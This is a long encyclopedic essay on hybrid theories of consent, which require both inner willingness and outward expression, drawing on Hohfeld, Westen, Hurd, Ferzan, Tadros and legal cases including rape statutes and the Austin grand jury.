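# Hybrid theories of consent: requiring both inner willingness and outward expression

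## What consent does, and the dispute over what it is

On a hybrid theory of consent, a person consents to an act only if they are inwardly willing for it to happen and express that willingness in words or conduct. Rival theories require only one of the two. The dispute arises in both moral philosophy and law, because in both fields consent often determines whether it is acceptable, for example, to operate on someone, have sex with them, or use their property or private information. Much of the present debate dates from 1996, when the journal *Legal Theory* published papers by Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander, who treated consent as a state of mind, and by Heidi Malm, who preferred to define it as the outward sign of a state of mind.

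### How consent removes a duty

Suppose Daniel is late for a flight and asks Ruth if he can take her car. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) begins from a case much like this. Before Ruth answers, Daniel has a duty to her not to take the car. If she consents, that duty lapses. He can then drive to the airport without wronging her, although the same drive before she consented would have violated her property rights.

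Ruth's consent covers Daniel but not his brother, and the car but not the golf clubs in the boot. Manson (2016) makes the same point in *Permissive Consent* with a vintage motorbike and a prize collection of cutlery. Her consent also does not settle whether Daniel ought to go. Renzo observes that taking the trip may still be wrong all things considered if it is unimportant and Ruth's family will struggle for days without a car. Conversely, Keiser (2022) notes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that someone who takes a car without asking, in order to drive a sick child to hospital, may act permissibly even if doing so wrongs the owner. Consent removes one particular objection, the one Ruth has because the car is hers.

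Lawyers and philosophers usually describe this in terms from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), whose analysis of rights is widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hohfeld noticed that people use the word "right" for several different relations. In the strict sense, a right is a claim against someone, who always has a corresponding duty. Ruth's right that Daniel not take her car and Daniel's duty not to take it are the same relation described in two ways. A privilege is the absence of a duty to refrain. Ruth already had the privilege of driving her own car. Once she consents, Daniel has it too, and she no longer has a right that he leave the car alone.

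Hohfeld used a separate term, "power", for the ability to bring about such a change. The legal theorist Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, treats consent as the exercise of such a power. On this view, when Ruth consents, she changes by her own choice what Daniel has a duty to do.

Promising is also an exercise of a power, but it puts a duty on the person who makes the promise, whereas consent lifts a duty from the person who receives it. Westen (2004), in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, uses Hohfeld's terms to explain that a promise gives its recipient a right, while consent in tort and criminal law gives only a privilege. If Ruth promises on Monday that Daniel will have the car on Friday, she has to leave it for him. If she merely consents to his taking it, she can still drive it away herself on Friday without breaking a duty to him. Westen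 also compares consent with the assignment of property. If Ruth had signed the car over to Daniel, he would have gained a power of his own and could have given his brother permission to drive it.

Healey (2022) points out in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that without the power to consent, people's rights to exclude others from their bodies, property and private information would rule out a dental check-up, a hug or a game of football. Most writers accordingly ground consent in autonomy, roughly a person's control over their own life, but this leaves open how a person exercises the power.

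### Giving consent and giving valid consent

Everyday talk about consent mixes two questions that Dougherty (2021) separates in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*. The first is what giving consent consists in, that is, whether a mental attitude is enough or some outward behaviour is required. The second is when consent succeeds in creating a permission, which depends on how informed, free and competent the consent-giver is. Philosophers call consent valid when it meets these conditions.

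Manson illustrates the second question with a man who asks to kiss a woman's hand. She nods and offers it. If he has told her he will kill her if she refuses, or if he is impersonating her lover, he has no permission, even though her gestures are the same. The car case can be varied in similar ways. Ruth might hand over the keys because Daniel threatens her, or because she takes him for his twin brother, or she might be eight years old. In Westen's terms, she lacks freedom in the first case, knowledge in the second and competence in the third.

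The knowledge condition covers more than who is asking. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires that people understand what they are authorising. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, adds a limit on content. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely and knowingly someone enters into it.

The two questions are not completely separate. Manson suggests that the woman who nods under threat may lack the mental act that consent requires, in which case she has given no consent at all, rather than invalid consent. Ferzan would prefer the word "assent" for choices that fall short of changing anyone's duties. But the distinction is clear enough to isolate the dispute. When an adult owner is under no pressure and knows who is asking and for what, the remaining question, as Dougherty (2019) frames it in *Consent,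 Communication, and Abandonment*, is what she needs to do to consent.

### Three accounts

On the mental-state account, the right attitude is enough for consent. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that this attitude is waiving one's moral or legal objection to the act, and that words or gestures are only evidence of it.

On the performative account, consent is a public act that itself creates the permission, just as saying the right words christens a ship. The permission holds even if the person who gave it was privately reluctant.

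On the hybrid account, consent requires both inner willingness and outward expression. As Bolinger (2019) formulates it in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, a person consents to another's act if and only if they have the relevant attitude towards it and communicate that attitude to the other person.

If W stands for "the consent-giver is willing" and E for "the consent-giver expresses willingness", the accounts equate consent with W, with E, and with W and E together. Equating consent with E slightly oversimplifies the performative account, since few of its defenders think that bare noises or movements can give permission. The blog post *Overview on the metaphysics of consent*, summarising a handbook chapter by Hubert Schnüriger, suggests the example of someone who signs a contract in a language they cannot read, and so makes the movements without performing the act. Schnüriger concludes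 that a performative account already allows for a mental element, and that most hybrid models add little. Bolinger also calls the boundary between performative and hybrid accounts tenuous if an intention to communicate permission can serve as the inner attitude.

But meaning to say yes is different from being willing. Someone can say yes intentionally, and intend the listener to rely on it, while still privately objecting. The hybrid account, as defined here, requires willingness.

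### Wronging someone and deserving blame

Much of the argument between these accounts depends on criminal law's distinction between wronging someone and being culpable. A person wrongs someone by violating their right, and is culpable if they deserve blame for how they acted, given what they intended, knew or should have known. Ferzan gives an example of each without the other. A driver who runs someone over purely by accident has wronged them but is not culpable. A gunman who shoots at someone to kill them, without knowing they are already dead, has not killed anyone, but he is as culpable as a murderer and the law can punish him for the attempt.

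Suppose a mutual friend whom Daniel has every reason to trust tells him that Ruth has agreed to let him take her car, when she hasn't. Daniel wrongs her by taking it, but he hardly deserves blame. Now suppose instead that he takes the car expecting her to object, while Ruth, watching from a window, thinks he is welcome to it. A mental-state theorist will hold that he is culpable but has not wronged her.

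Mental-state theorists need this distinction because their account would otherwise allow people to take things on the chance that the owner did not mind. The distinction lets Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, maintain that consent can exist without being communicated while still condemning those who act without evidence of it.

Keiser accepts the distinction between culpability and wrongdoing but denies that it settles the matter. Someone who fires a partly loaded gun at another person's head, not knowing where the bullet is, wrongs that person even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Taking an unjustified risk of violating someone's rights can therefore itself wrong that person. If so, someone who is merely culpable with respect to taking the car against Ruth's will may still wrong her by gambling with her rights. A mental-state theorist could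 reply that the gambling is a separate offence and doesn't affect Ruth's consent to the drive. Keiser thinks this reply begs the question, since whether the risk is separate from consent is part of the dispute. Her argument does seem to show that "he is merely culpable" is too quick in high-stakes cases, but it is less obvious that someone who borrows a mug is risking much.

### Four cases with a car

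Ruth may be willing or unwilling, and she may say yes or stay silent. That gives four cases.

| Ruth's attitude and expression | Mental-state account | Performative account | Hybrid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and says yes | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Willing, but silent | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Unwilling, but says yes | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Unwilling, and silent | No consent | No consent | No consent |

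The accounts agree when Ruth's mind and her words match, and disagree when they do not.

Ruth is at the window, willing but silent. Daniel does not know she is at home, so her silence conveys nothing to him. In other cases, silence may express acceptance. Ferzan describes a son who habitually kicks her chair at dinner and usually gets snapped at. On an evening when she does not mind and lets it pass, her failure to object arguably expresses acceptance, and a hybrid theorist could count it as consent. On the mental-state account, Ruth has consented and Daniel does not wrong her, although he is to blame if he had no good reason to think her willing. On the performative and hybrid accounts, he takes the car without consent.

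People have different intuitions about such cases. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father does not want his son to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo considers this consent, but grants that the son still wrongs his father by disrespecting him and that other people may see only forgiveness. Dougherty, who argues that consent requires outward behaviour, doubts that more examples like this will change anyone's mind.

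A theorist who denies that Ruth consented, since she said nothing, can still judge Daniel less harshly than an ordinary car thief. Dougherty remarks that stealing a pear and murdering an innocent person are both impermissible, but that nobody thinks them equally bad. By the same reasoning, taking a car from an owner who is willing but has not said so can be a much smaller wrong than taking it from one who objects.

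An insincere yes is harder to picture, because we are assuming that no one has threatened or deceived the person who says it. Manson gives the example of a woman who has bought a vintage motorcycle that she believes does not work. Her boss asks to ride it. She would never allow this if the motorcycle worked, but she wants to please the boss, so she says yes and plans to look surprised when it fails to start. It starts, and the boss rides off. On the mental-state account, the boss has wronged her, though blamelessly. Manson finds that hard to believe, because she freely set out to make the boss think that she was giving permission.

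A critic might attribute the problem to her ignorance about the engine, which would make it a problem of validity. The car case can avoid that complication. Ruth says yes in front of friends to seem generous, sure that Daniel will call a taxi, and he takes the keys. She is mistaken about what he will do, but not about the car.

On the performative account, Daniel has Ruth's consent and does her no wrong. On the hybrid account, he has her expression of consent but not her willingness, so he wrongs her, though he is not to blame. Mental-state theorists reach the same verdict. A hybrid theorist therefore agrees with performative theorists about Ruth's silence at the window and with mental-state theorists about her insincere yes, and has to defend each verdict against the camp that rejects it.

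## Westen's distinctions: attitude, expression and legal effect

Lawyers use the word "consent" for Ruth's private willingness, for her spoken yes, and for the legal result, which is that Daniel may now take the car without committing an offence. Westen, a criminal law scholar at the University of Michigan, set out to separate these uses in his 2004 essay on common confusions about consent and, at book length, in *The Logic of Consent*. Both works draw mostly on rape cases, because criminal courts argue about consent most often there, but the distinctions also apply to borrowing a car.

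### Three pairs

In its broadest legal sense, consent is any form of acquiescence. Westen distinguishes factual from legal acquiescence, attitudinal from expressive, and actual from imputed.

Westen defines factual consent as an actual choice, in mind or in expression, whatever its legal effect. A person can make this choice by wanting the thing outright, preferring it to the alternatives they believe they have, or being so indifferent that they leave the decision to others. Legal consent is anything a person does or experiences that is enough, in the relevant jurisdiction, to give the recipient a defence.

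Lawmakers writing about sex with minors use "consent" in two senses. Some provide that an underage girl's consent is no defence, and others that she is too young to consent. The result in court is the same, but a rule that her consent is no defence presupposes that she can give it, so there the word refers to her actual choice. Lawmakers who call her too young to consent mean that she lacks the competence the law requires before it will leave the decision to her, not that she is unable to want or choose something.

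Mental-state theorists and performative theorists disagree about whether consent is attitudinal, something the consent-giver experiences, or expressive, something they do. Jurisdictions also differ. Canadian law locates consent in the complainant's mind, as the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ewanchuk* (1999), while Minnesota's legislature defined it as "words or overt actions" that indicate agreement.

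Consent is actual when someone has chosen, inwardly or outwardly, and imputed when they have not but the law treats them as if they had. Imputed consent can override an explicit refusal. Under the marital rape exemption, which some jurisdictions still had when Westen wrote, marriage counted as a woman's agreement to all later sex with her husband. Some jurisdictions also treated a person as still consenting if they agreed to sex and then changed their mind partway through.

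*Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd 2005), a review of the book, lists the three other, more benign kinds of imputed consent that Westen recognises. Constructive consent extends a person's agreement to whatever normally comes with the thing agreed to. An amateur hockey player who steps onto the rink constructively consents to cross-checking, a serious but common foul. Informed consent, in Westen's sense rather than the medical one, treats agreement to a risk as agreement to the resulting harm, as when a patient accepts a small chance of blindness from laser eye surgery and then goes blind. Hypothetical consent covers people who cannot choose at the time but would have agreed, such as an unconscious accident victim who needs a blood transfusion.

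### How the pairs cross

Three two-way contrasts could yield eight kinds of consent, but some of the combinations are impossible. Factual consent cannot be imputed, because to impute consent is to pretend that someone made a choice they did not make. Every actual consent is an attitude, an expression or both. Every imputed consent is a legal consent, because the purpose of the fiction is to give someone a defence.

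Most legal consent, however, is not fictional. It is an actual choice made with enough competence, knowledge and freedom to satisfy the law, which Westen calls prescriptive consent. Prescriptive consent is an attitude or an expression that meets these further conditions, not a separate third element. When Ruth hands over the keys because Daniel threatens her, she consents factually but not prescriptively.

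In the definitions that Hurd quotes from the book, a prescriptive attitude requires actual competence, knowledge and freedom, but a prescriptive expression requires only that the consent-giver appear to have them. Suppose a gunman hidden behind a door forces Ruth to smile and hand over the keys, and Daniel does not know about the gunman. Her expression can be prescriptive consent because she appears free, but her attitude cannot be because she is not actually free.

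Three rape statutes use "consent" in different ways. Canada's Criminal Code of 1970 made it rape for a man to have intercourse with a woman other than his wife without her consent, or with her consent if he had obtained it by threats, by impersonating her husband or by lying about the nature of the act. The drafters needed this list because they used "consent" factually, to mean a bare choice that might or might not excuse the man. The English act of 1976 referred only to a woman who "does not consent", so the word's meaning had to include the requirements of freedom, knowledge and competence. Courts in both countries took consent to be an attitude. Minnesota's statute also uses the word prescriptively, as the English act does, but applies the conditions to an expression.

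| | Factual consent | Prescriptive consent |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Canada, 1970 | England, 1976 |
| Expression | None of the three statutes | Minnesota |

A legislature could fill the empty cell by defining consent as words or conduct and then listing the threats and frauds that make that consent legally ineffective.

If a woman chose sex freely and knowingly, an English judge could acquit the man by finding that she consented, whereas a Canadian judge would have to add that she consented validly, voluntarily or lawfully. What Canadian lawyers called invalid consent, lawyers in Delaware, which has a statute of the English type, call no consent. Ferzan and Westen (2017), in *How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape*, compare the Canadian code with the Delaware statute and find that legislatures can prohibit exactly the same conduct with either formula, so neither inherently protects women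 better.

Ferzan and Westen still prefer the Canadian pattern because it separates two inquiries. The first, whether someone acquiesced at all, is largely a question of fact. The second is whether they had enough freedom, knowledge and capacity for the acquiescence to count. That depends on what the law should protect people from, which reasonable people disagree about. Ferzan and Westen call bare acquiescence "assent", the word Ferzan prefers. An unconscious person does not even assent, while a person who submits at gunpoint assents but does not consent. They stress that the crime against the person at gunpoint may be just as grave.

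### The Austin grand jury

In 1992 a man with a knife broke into a woman's apartment in Austin, Texas, and raped her. She had told him she would submit if he wore a condom, because she feared that he would stab her if she resisted and that she might contract HIV. A grand jury refused to indict him.

Westen suggests that the jurors misunderstood the question. The prosecutor was asking about consent in the English sense, and the jurors may have answered in the Canadian one. In the Canadian sense the woman did consent, in mind and in word, because she preferred to submit rather than be stabbed. Westen doubts that the jurors were moral monsters, since Austin had one of the country's more sophisticated sexual assault programmes and the district attorney later called the jurors a pretty good group.

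This is a conjecture about private deliberations. Hurd notes that the grand jury gave no explanation, although an unnamed participant later said that several members had mistaken the woman's bargain for consent. That fits Westen's diagnosis, but it would also fit prejudice about how a victim ought to behave. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Four Concepts of Consent and their Relevance to Sexual Offences* (2015) reports that a second grand jury did indict the man and that he received a forty-year sentence.

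The evidence of this confusion is firmer among scholars who write about consent. Ferzan and Westen cite Jed Rubenfeld, a law professor at Yale, who argued that the law recognizes that some minors consent to sex, and that states punish the sex as immoral and harmful even though it is consensual. They reply that such a minor has assented, but did not necessarily have the freedom and knowledge needed to consent. Tort lawyers may have a similar problem. In an abstract that LexBlog (2026) reproduces, the legal scholar Ken Simons traces some of their disputes to a failure to distinguish the categories of consent that preclude liability.

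### Terrorized Susan and Undercover Mark

The grand jury confused factual with legal consent. Westen thinks scholars make a different mistake when they assume that either attitude or expression must be the correct definition of consent. He tests this assumption on two cases, both loosely based on real prosecutions. He imagines a statute that prohibits sex without consent and sex with consent given in fear of bodily harm, and courts that have not yet decided whether "consent" refers to what a person feels or what they show.

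Susan's violent boyfriend orders her to bring a stranger in from the street and have sex with him, and threatens to beat her severely if she does not. He watches from behind a door. She hides her fear so well that the stranger thinks she is attracted to him.

Mark's partner has tortured him into sex and has promised to do it again the next night. The police tell Mark that juries rarely convict without injuries or a recording, so he has cameras installed and agrees to call for help if he wants it. When his partner threatens him again, Mark considers calling the police, but decides to go through with the sex to get the evidence and pretends to be terrified throughout.

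If consent is an attitude, Susan did not consent, because she did not freely acquiesce in her mind. Her boyfriend is guilty of rape, and so is the passer-by, unless he can rely on the separate requirement of a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Mark's partner is guilty only of attempted rape, because Mark was not in fact submitting out of fear.

If consent is an expression, Mark's partner is guilty of the completed crime, because Mark communicated terror to him. The passer-by has committed no offence, because Susan communicated willingness to him. Her boyfriend is still guilty, because he saw her beg before she complied. Susan therefore expresses willingness to one man and fear to another on the same evening, so any theory with an expression condition needs a rule for whose understanding counts.

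Westen labels Susan's case "in word but not in mind" and Mark's "in mind but not in word". These labels are looser than his definitions, because at the factual level both people consent both in mind and in word. Susan prefers obeying to being beaten, which is enough for factual consent in mind. Mark tells his partner that he will do anything to avoid the pain, which is a factual expression of acquiescence. They differ in that Susan is not actually free, while Mark only appears not to be.

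### Two kinds of harm

Westen distinguishes two harms to explain why a legislature might choose either rule. The primary harm of a crime is the harm the law exists to prevent. For murder, it is the loss of a life. For rape, it is undergoing sex that one has not chosen for oneself with the competence, knowledge and freedom to which the law entitles one. The dignitary harm is the contempt an offender shows for the victim's interest. It varies with the primary harm, so a murderer inflicts a greater dignitary harm than a vandal.

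Susan's boyfriend and Mark's partner inflict the same degree of dignitary harm. Of the two, only the boyfriend also inflicts the primary harm, although Mark's partner believes that he does too. The passer-by inflicts the primary harm without the dignitary harm. Susan undergoes sex that she did not freely choose, but he shows her no contempt because he reasonably believes that she wants it.

An expression rule matches liability to the dignitary harm. It also has the advantage of tying guilt to what the defendant could infer, because blaming someone means attributing hatred, callousness or carelessness to them, and the passer-by displayed none of these. No legal system applies an attitude rule alone, at least where force is involved. Alone, it looks much worse than an expression rule, because the passer-by would be guilty and Mark's partner would not. In practice, the requirement of a guilty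 mind protects the passer-by, and Mark's partner can be convicted of an attempt.

With these additions the two rules produce nearly the same results, but they still differ in how they grade offenses. Under an attitude rule, a court can convict Susan's boyfriend of rape and Mark's partner of attempted rape, which recognizes that only Susan suffered the primary harm. Westen compares this with murder. If two people do everything they can to kill and only one succeeds, only that one is a murderer. An expression rule is closer to larceny, which requires taking and carrying away someone's property with the aim of keeping it for good. A thief whom the police catch an hour later is as guilty of larceny as one who gets away, even though the first thief's victim gets the property back.

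Whether to grade crimes by their results is an old dispute. Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar, argues that offenders deserve punishment only for what they intended and were willing to do, so it is unjust to punish them more because harm resulted. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that results matter because it is right to feel relief when a crime fails and grief and anger when it succeeds. Westen draws on both. He agrees with Ashworth that results do not change what an offender deserves, but he also thinks, following a suggestion in Plato's *Laws*, that a state may feel less driven to impose the full deserved punishment when nobody was hurt, and may show some leniency. It may also choose not to, as the drafters of the American Model Penal Code did when they gave no weight to resulting harm in punishing attempts.

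For this reason he calls the choice between attitude and expression one of policy. A state that wants resulting harm to affect punishment will lean towards an attitude rule, one that does not will lean towards an expression rule, and neither has misunderstood consent. The argument is persuasive about criminal codes, where a legislature can draft several offences that work together. It does not help much with Ruth and Daniel, because deciding how to grade attempts does not settle whether Daniel wronged Ruth by taking the car while she stood silently at the window.

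### What a hybrid rule would do

Westen does not work out who would consent under a rule that requires both an attitude and an expression, but we can infer this from his scheme. Suppose that a person consents only if they freely acquiesce in their mind and also express free acquiescence to the recipient. Susan does not consent under this rule because she expresses free acquiescence to the passer-by without having it, and Mark does not consent because he has it but does not express it.

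| Defendant | Attitude rule | Expression rule | Hybrid rule (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's boyfriend | Rape | Rape | Rape |
| The passer-by | Rape, unless he lacked a guilty mind | No offence | Rape, unless he lacked a guilty mind |
| Mark's partner | Attempted rape | Rape | Rape |

A hybrid rule thus gives the same result as the attitude rule in the passer-by's case and the same result as the expression rule in the case of Mark's partner. Either kind of harm is enough to make the sex non-consensual. This result is attractive to someone whose main concern is to protect the consent-giver.

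A hybrid rule has drawbacks by Westen's own standards. His reason for an attitude rule is that it lets courts distinguish what happened to Susan from what happened to Mark, and a hybrid rule removes that distinction by giving the boyfriend and Mark's partner the same conviction. One of his reasons for an expression rule is that it ties guilt to what the defendant could have known, but under a hybrid rule the passer-by again depends on a separate defence. A legislature could restore the grading by creating two offences, one for a missing attitude and a lesser one for a missing expression. But the separate offences would then draw the distinction, and it is not obvious what the combined definition of consent would add.

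The verdicts also depend on the word "freely". A rule that combined the two conditions only at the factual level would find consent in both cases, since Susan and Mark each acquiesce in mind and in expression. Requiring both conditions therefore does not exclude coercion. A hybrid rule needs a legal test of freedom as much as single-condition rules do, and on the book's definitions it needs two, because the attitude must actually be free and the expression must appear free.

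Westen describes the conceptions of consent that lawyers use, and he says he takes no position on where the line between rape and sex should fall. He is not a hybrid theorist, but his account allows for a hybrid definition. He writes that consent can be a mental state, an expression "or both". He also writes that no single jurisdiction can define consent as an attitude as opposed to an expression and, at the same time, as an expression as opposed to an attitude. That rules out two competing definitions at once, but not one definition with two parts.

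Drafters do not always notice the difference between consent as an attitude and consent as an expression. Ferzan and Westen quote a Princeton University policy whose first sentence defines consent by what a reasonable person would take someone's words and actions to mean, while its second makes consent depend on whether each partner willingly chooses to take part. They consider this equivocation, though it could be read sympathetically as a hybrid rule. The policy does not state whether a student has to meet both standards or either one.

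Westen eventually favored the internal-choice view over the hybrid one. In the 2017 paper, he and Ferzan both hold that some version of the internal-choice view better captures the harm of rape. They describe a hitchhiker who becomes convinced that the driver will kill her and feigns desire to survive. Washington State defines consent by words or conduct, so its courts would have to conclude that she suffered no harm of the kind that its rape law addresses. Westen and Ferzan still allow that an expressive rule may be worth having as a precaution, because it protects people whom an attitude rule would miss in practice. By then Westen had also joined Alexander and Hurd in arguing that consent does not require communication.

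### What the reviewers disputed

Hurd admired the book but objected to its starting point. A woman who submits at knifepoint gives her attacker no right to do anything, so in Hurd's view she has not consented in any sense, factual or otherwise. Westen wants to distinguish her state of mind from that of a woman who fights until she is overpowered. Hurd questions why the distinction matters. She argues that it might have mattered in an age that valued a woman's chastity above her life, but that no one should now think less of a woman who submits to save her life.

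She grants that the disagreement may be largely verbal, since she would be content to call forced submission "acquiescence". But if juries confuse factual with legal consent, she argues, the remedy is to stop using one word for both. This seems right, and Westen came close to accepting it when he and Ferzan adopted "assent" twelve years later. Ordinary usage also supports her. In a comment under the Philosophical Disquisitions post, someone signing as the survivor of the Austin attack insists that there was nothing consensual about it. Renaming factual consent does not remove the distinction, because courts still have to establish whether someone acquiesced before they can ask whether the acquiescence counts as legal consent.

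Hurd also doubts that accepting a risk is a form of imputed consent. A jogger who crosses Central Park at dusk may know the risk of being mugged, but nobody thinks this gives the mugger a defence. She concludes that Westen's conditions for this kind of consent cannot distinguish the jogger from the hockey player.

Hurd's remaining objection, which matters most for a hybrid theory, is that Westen should have dismissed expressive consent as a confusion. He calls attitudinal consent the core conception and finds several faults with the expressive one, yet he uses both throughout the book. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may shout "yes" involuntarily, and an immigrant in an 1891 case held out her arm in a queue without realising that a doctor was about to vaccinate her. Hurd argues that neither outward sign amounts to consent, however innocent the person who relied on it. In her view, people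 who insist on an expression are proposing how the law should define consent in order to convict the reckless and spare the innocent, and the law already has rules on attempts and excuses for those purposes.

These examples show that an expression is not sufficient for consent, which hybrid theorists already accept. To refute a hybrid theory, Hurd needs a case in which someone consents without any expression. She gives the example of a person who is completely paralysed and cannot speak. If consent has to be an act, she argues, such a person has lost the power to make anyone's touch consensual, and it would be cruel to add that to their other losses.

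Ferzan (2006) also reviewed Westen's book, in *Clarifying Consent*. She responded to it most fully ten years later, in her article on consent and culpability. There she keeps Westen's distinctions but asks which of the conceptions is what consent really is, a question he sets aside in his essay. She answers that consent is willed acquiescence, a person's inner decision that the act is all right with them.

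Ferzan reaches her view by comparing consent with other normative powers. A promise has to reach someone, because a silent vow creates no duty to anybody else. But a person who decides never to come back for an old bicycle has abandoned it, she argues, even if nobody else knows. The law requires some outward act of relinquishment, which Ferzan attributes to the need for evidence. She thinks consent resembles abandonment, because letting a person's choice settle the matter best respects their control over their own boundaries. A critic could reply that abandonment is a poor model, since it leaves the bicycle free for anyone to take, while consent is usually addressed to a particular person.

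Ferzan also appeals to the real cases behind Susan and Mark, arguing that in both the inner state is the better guide to whether the person was wronged. The woman in the California case said yes but felt wronged. The complainant in the New York case, a prisoner who helped the authorities catch another inmate, showed fear but did not feel wronged, and the court held that his actual willingness ruled out a conviction for rape.

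Ferzan is correspondingly sceptical of dignitary harm as a basis for the offence. Going ahead without knowing whether one's partner is willing is disrespectful, but so is fantasising about someone else during sex, and she doubts that disrespect alone is comparable to what rape laws normally punish. Her position challenges Westen's claim that the choice of rule follows from a policy about results. She believes that attempts deserve the same punishment as completed crimes, which on his account should incline her towards an expression rule. She prefers an attitude rule anyway because, even if the punishment would be the same, she thinks it inaccurate to call something rape if the supposed victim did not experience it as a violation of their autonomy.

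## What a hybrid account requires

Westen leaves room for a two-part definition of consent but does not write one out. A workable definition needs a third part as well, because a person can have the right attitude and say the right words without the one having anything to do with the other. If A is the consent-giver, B the recipient and X the act, then A consents to B's doing X if and only if:

1. A has attitude M towards B's doing X;
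2. A does something that expresses M;
3. what A does is suitably connected to M.

Bolinger includes the third condition in the second by requiring A to communicate the attitude to B, which nobody does by coincidence. Keeping them separate helps because each of the three conditions can mean several things. The cases below assume that the consent-giver is competent, informed and under no pressure.

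### The attitude

Desire is the most obvious candidate for M, but people can permit things they do not want, as when Bolinger's host lets someone he dislikes come to his party. Schnüriger's handbook chapter nonetheless includes desire, according to *Overview on the metaphysics of consent*. Wanting something also falls short of permitting it. Renzo imagines a device that reliably reports other people's desires. If it shows Daniel that Ruth would like him to have her car, he knows it is worth asking her, but he still has to wait, because she may decide against it.

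Hurd takes M to be an intention that B do X. Manson, in *Permissive consent*, finds two problems with this. Someone can consent reluctantly, as the least bad option, without intending the act to happen. It is also unclear how anyone can intend another person's action rather than hope for it.

Westen proposes acquiescence, which covers the reluctant host and even people who are indifferent. Keiser uses an even broader condition, merely not being opposed to the act, although she offers this as a simplified model and grants that people may prefer things they do not consent to. A person can come to have attitudes this weak without deciding to. That is awkward for a mental-state theorist who thinks of consent as something people do. It matters less to a hybrid theorist, who can treat the expression as the part of consent that a person does and require only that the attitude be present.

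Alexander's candidate, waiving an objection, is already a mental act. Renzo makes the same point by changing the imaginary device so that it lights up when someone waives a claim. It is then no longer obvious why Daniel should wait for Ruth to speak. But the better waiver fits the mental-state account, the harder it is to use in a hybrid one. If Ruth has already waived her objection in her mind, her words seem only to report it. A hybrid theorist has to treat the inner act as a decision that takes effect only when she expresses it, much as a signed letter of resignation takes effect only when the writer hands it in.

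M could also be an intention to give permission. Bolinger quotes Dougherty's 2015 remark that everyone should accept an intention as necessary because consent must be intentional. Unlike the other attitudes, this intention is one Ruth can have while she privately objects. If it is enough for M, the insincere yes she gives in front of her friends meets the requirement.

### Conventional signs

Malm (1996), in *The Ontological Status of Consent and its Implications for the Law*, describes one possible view of consent as the "signification of that state of mind via a conventionally recognized act". In her example, a woman sits eagerly in a car dealer's office with a cashier's cheque for a car she has test-driven four times. Malm writes that the woman has not consented to buy the car until she signs.

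Malm's verdict is hard to dispute, but buying a car also commits the buyer to paying for it. Alexander and colleagues accept that promises require communication and deny only that consent does. They could therefore agree with Malm about the purchase and still maintain that Ruth can permit Daniel to drive her car without communicating her consent.

Conventions need not be public or verbal. Malm allows that a couple may agree between themselves that certain behaviour counts as consent, and she finds it counterintuitive to blame someone for relying on a partner's clear but unspoken consent. Archard (1997), in *A Nod's as Good as a Wink*, considers a woman who orders a meal and a woman who gets into a cab and names a destination. Neither mentions money, but each may still have consented to pay. He also asks whether a woman who accepts an invitation to go back to someone's apartment for drinks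 has conveyed consent to sex. This is much less plausible, so a convention-based account has to establish which conventions exist and what they cover.

Malm's formula leaves open whether the state of mind has to be present. On one reading, nobody can signify an attitude they lack, so the second condition of the schema already includes the first. On the other, someone can signify an attitude they don't have. Keiser adopts the second reading when she defines behavioural consent as an action that signals willingness, though the signal may be disingenuous. Renzo lists Malm among those who require both a mental state and its communication, which is the hybrid reading.

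Renzo and Bolinger put Archard in the same group. But Bolinger also quotes Archard's 1998 book, *Sexual Consent*, as calling consent "an act rather than a state of mind", which would suit a performative theorist at least as well.

### Attempt, evidence and uptake

An expression can fail to reach the person it is meant for. In his 2016 book *Wrongs and Crimes*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros distinguishes three requirements that earlier writers tended to conflate. The weakest is that the consent-giver attempt to communicate. A stronger one is that they give the recipient enough evidence that they intend to release the recipient from a duty. The strongest requires both the attempt and uptake, meaning that the recipient realises the consent-giver is consenting. Tadros favours requiring only the attempt, though he takes no strong stance against the view that consent can be purely mental.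 Dougherty (2018) examines his arguments one by one in *On Wrongs and Crimes*.

Several of the arguments rest on cases where someone tries to consent and something goes wrong. The table adds Ruth at the window for comparison and assumes that everyone has the right attitude. Its verdicts follow from the definitions, but Tadros and Dougherty would each dispute whether some of those verdicts are right about consent.

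| Case | Attempt | Evidence | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is willing but silent at the window | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| A woman tries to consent by telepathy | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Brenda says yes in a language Ahmed does not know | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Jones mumbles a yes that Smith cannot make out | Consent | Probably no consent | No consent |
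| Sally emails a yes that Bill has not yet read | Consent | Arguably consent | Depends on whether later uptake counts |

In the mumbling case, Smith asks to borrow Jones's shirt and is unsure what Jones replied. Tadros thinks Smith is right to be unsure whether Jones consented. If consent required uptake, Smith would have no reason for doubt. He knows he did not understand the answer, so he could conclude that Jones did not consent. Dougherty replies that anyone who already favours uptake will say Smith is right to be unsure only about whether Jones tried to consent. Dougherty thinks the case favours neither side.

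In the email case, Bill asks on Monday to borrow Sally's car on Wednesday. Sally emails her permission on Tuesday, but Bill doesn't read the message until Thursday. An uptake requirement seems to imply that she did not consent until Thursday, a day too late, whereas Tadros thinks she consented on Tuesday and Bill found out afterwards.

Dougherty answers with the philosopher Hallie Liberto's account of delayed promises. Bertha posts Adam a letter promising to be monogamous, then spends a night with her ex before it arrives. Liberto holds that Bertha has broken a promissory obligation, but only because Adam eventually reads the letter. If Bertha had intercepted it, she would have had no such obligation. Adam's later reading of the letter therefore affects what Bertha owed him earlier. By the same reasoning, Bill had permission on Wednesday because he reads the email on Thursday.

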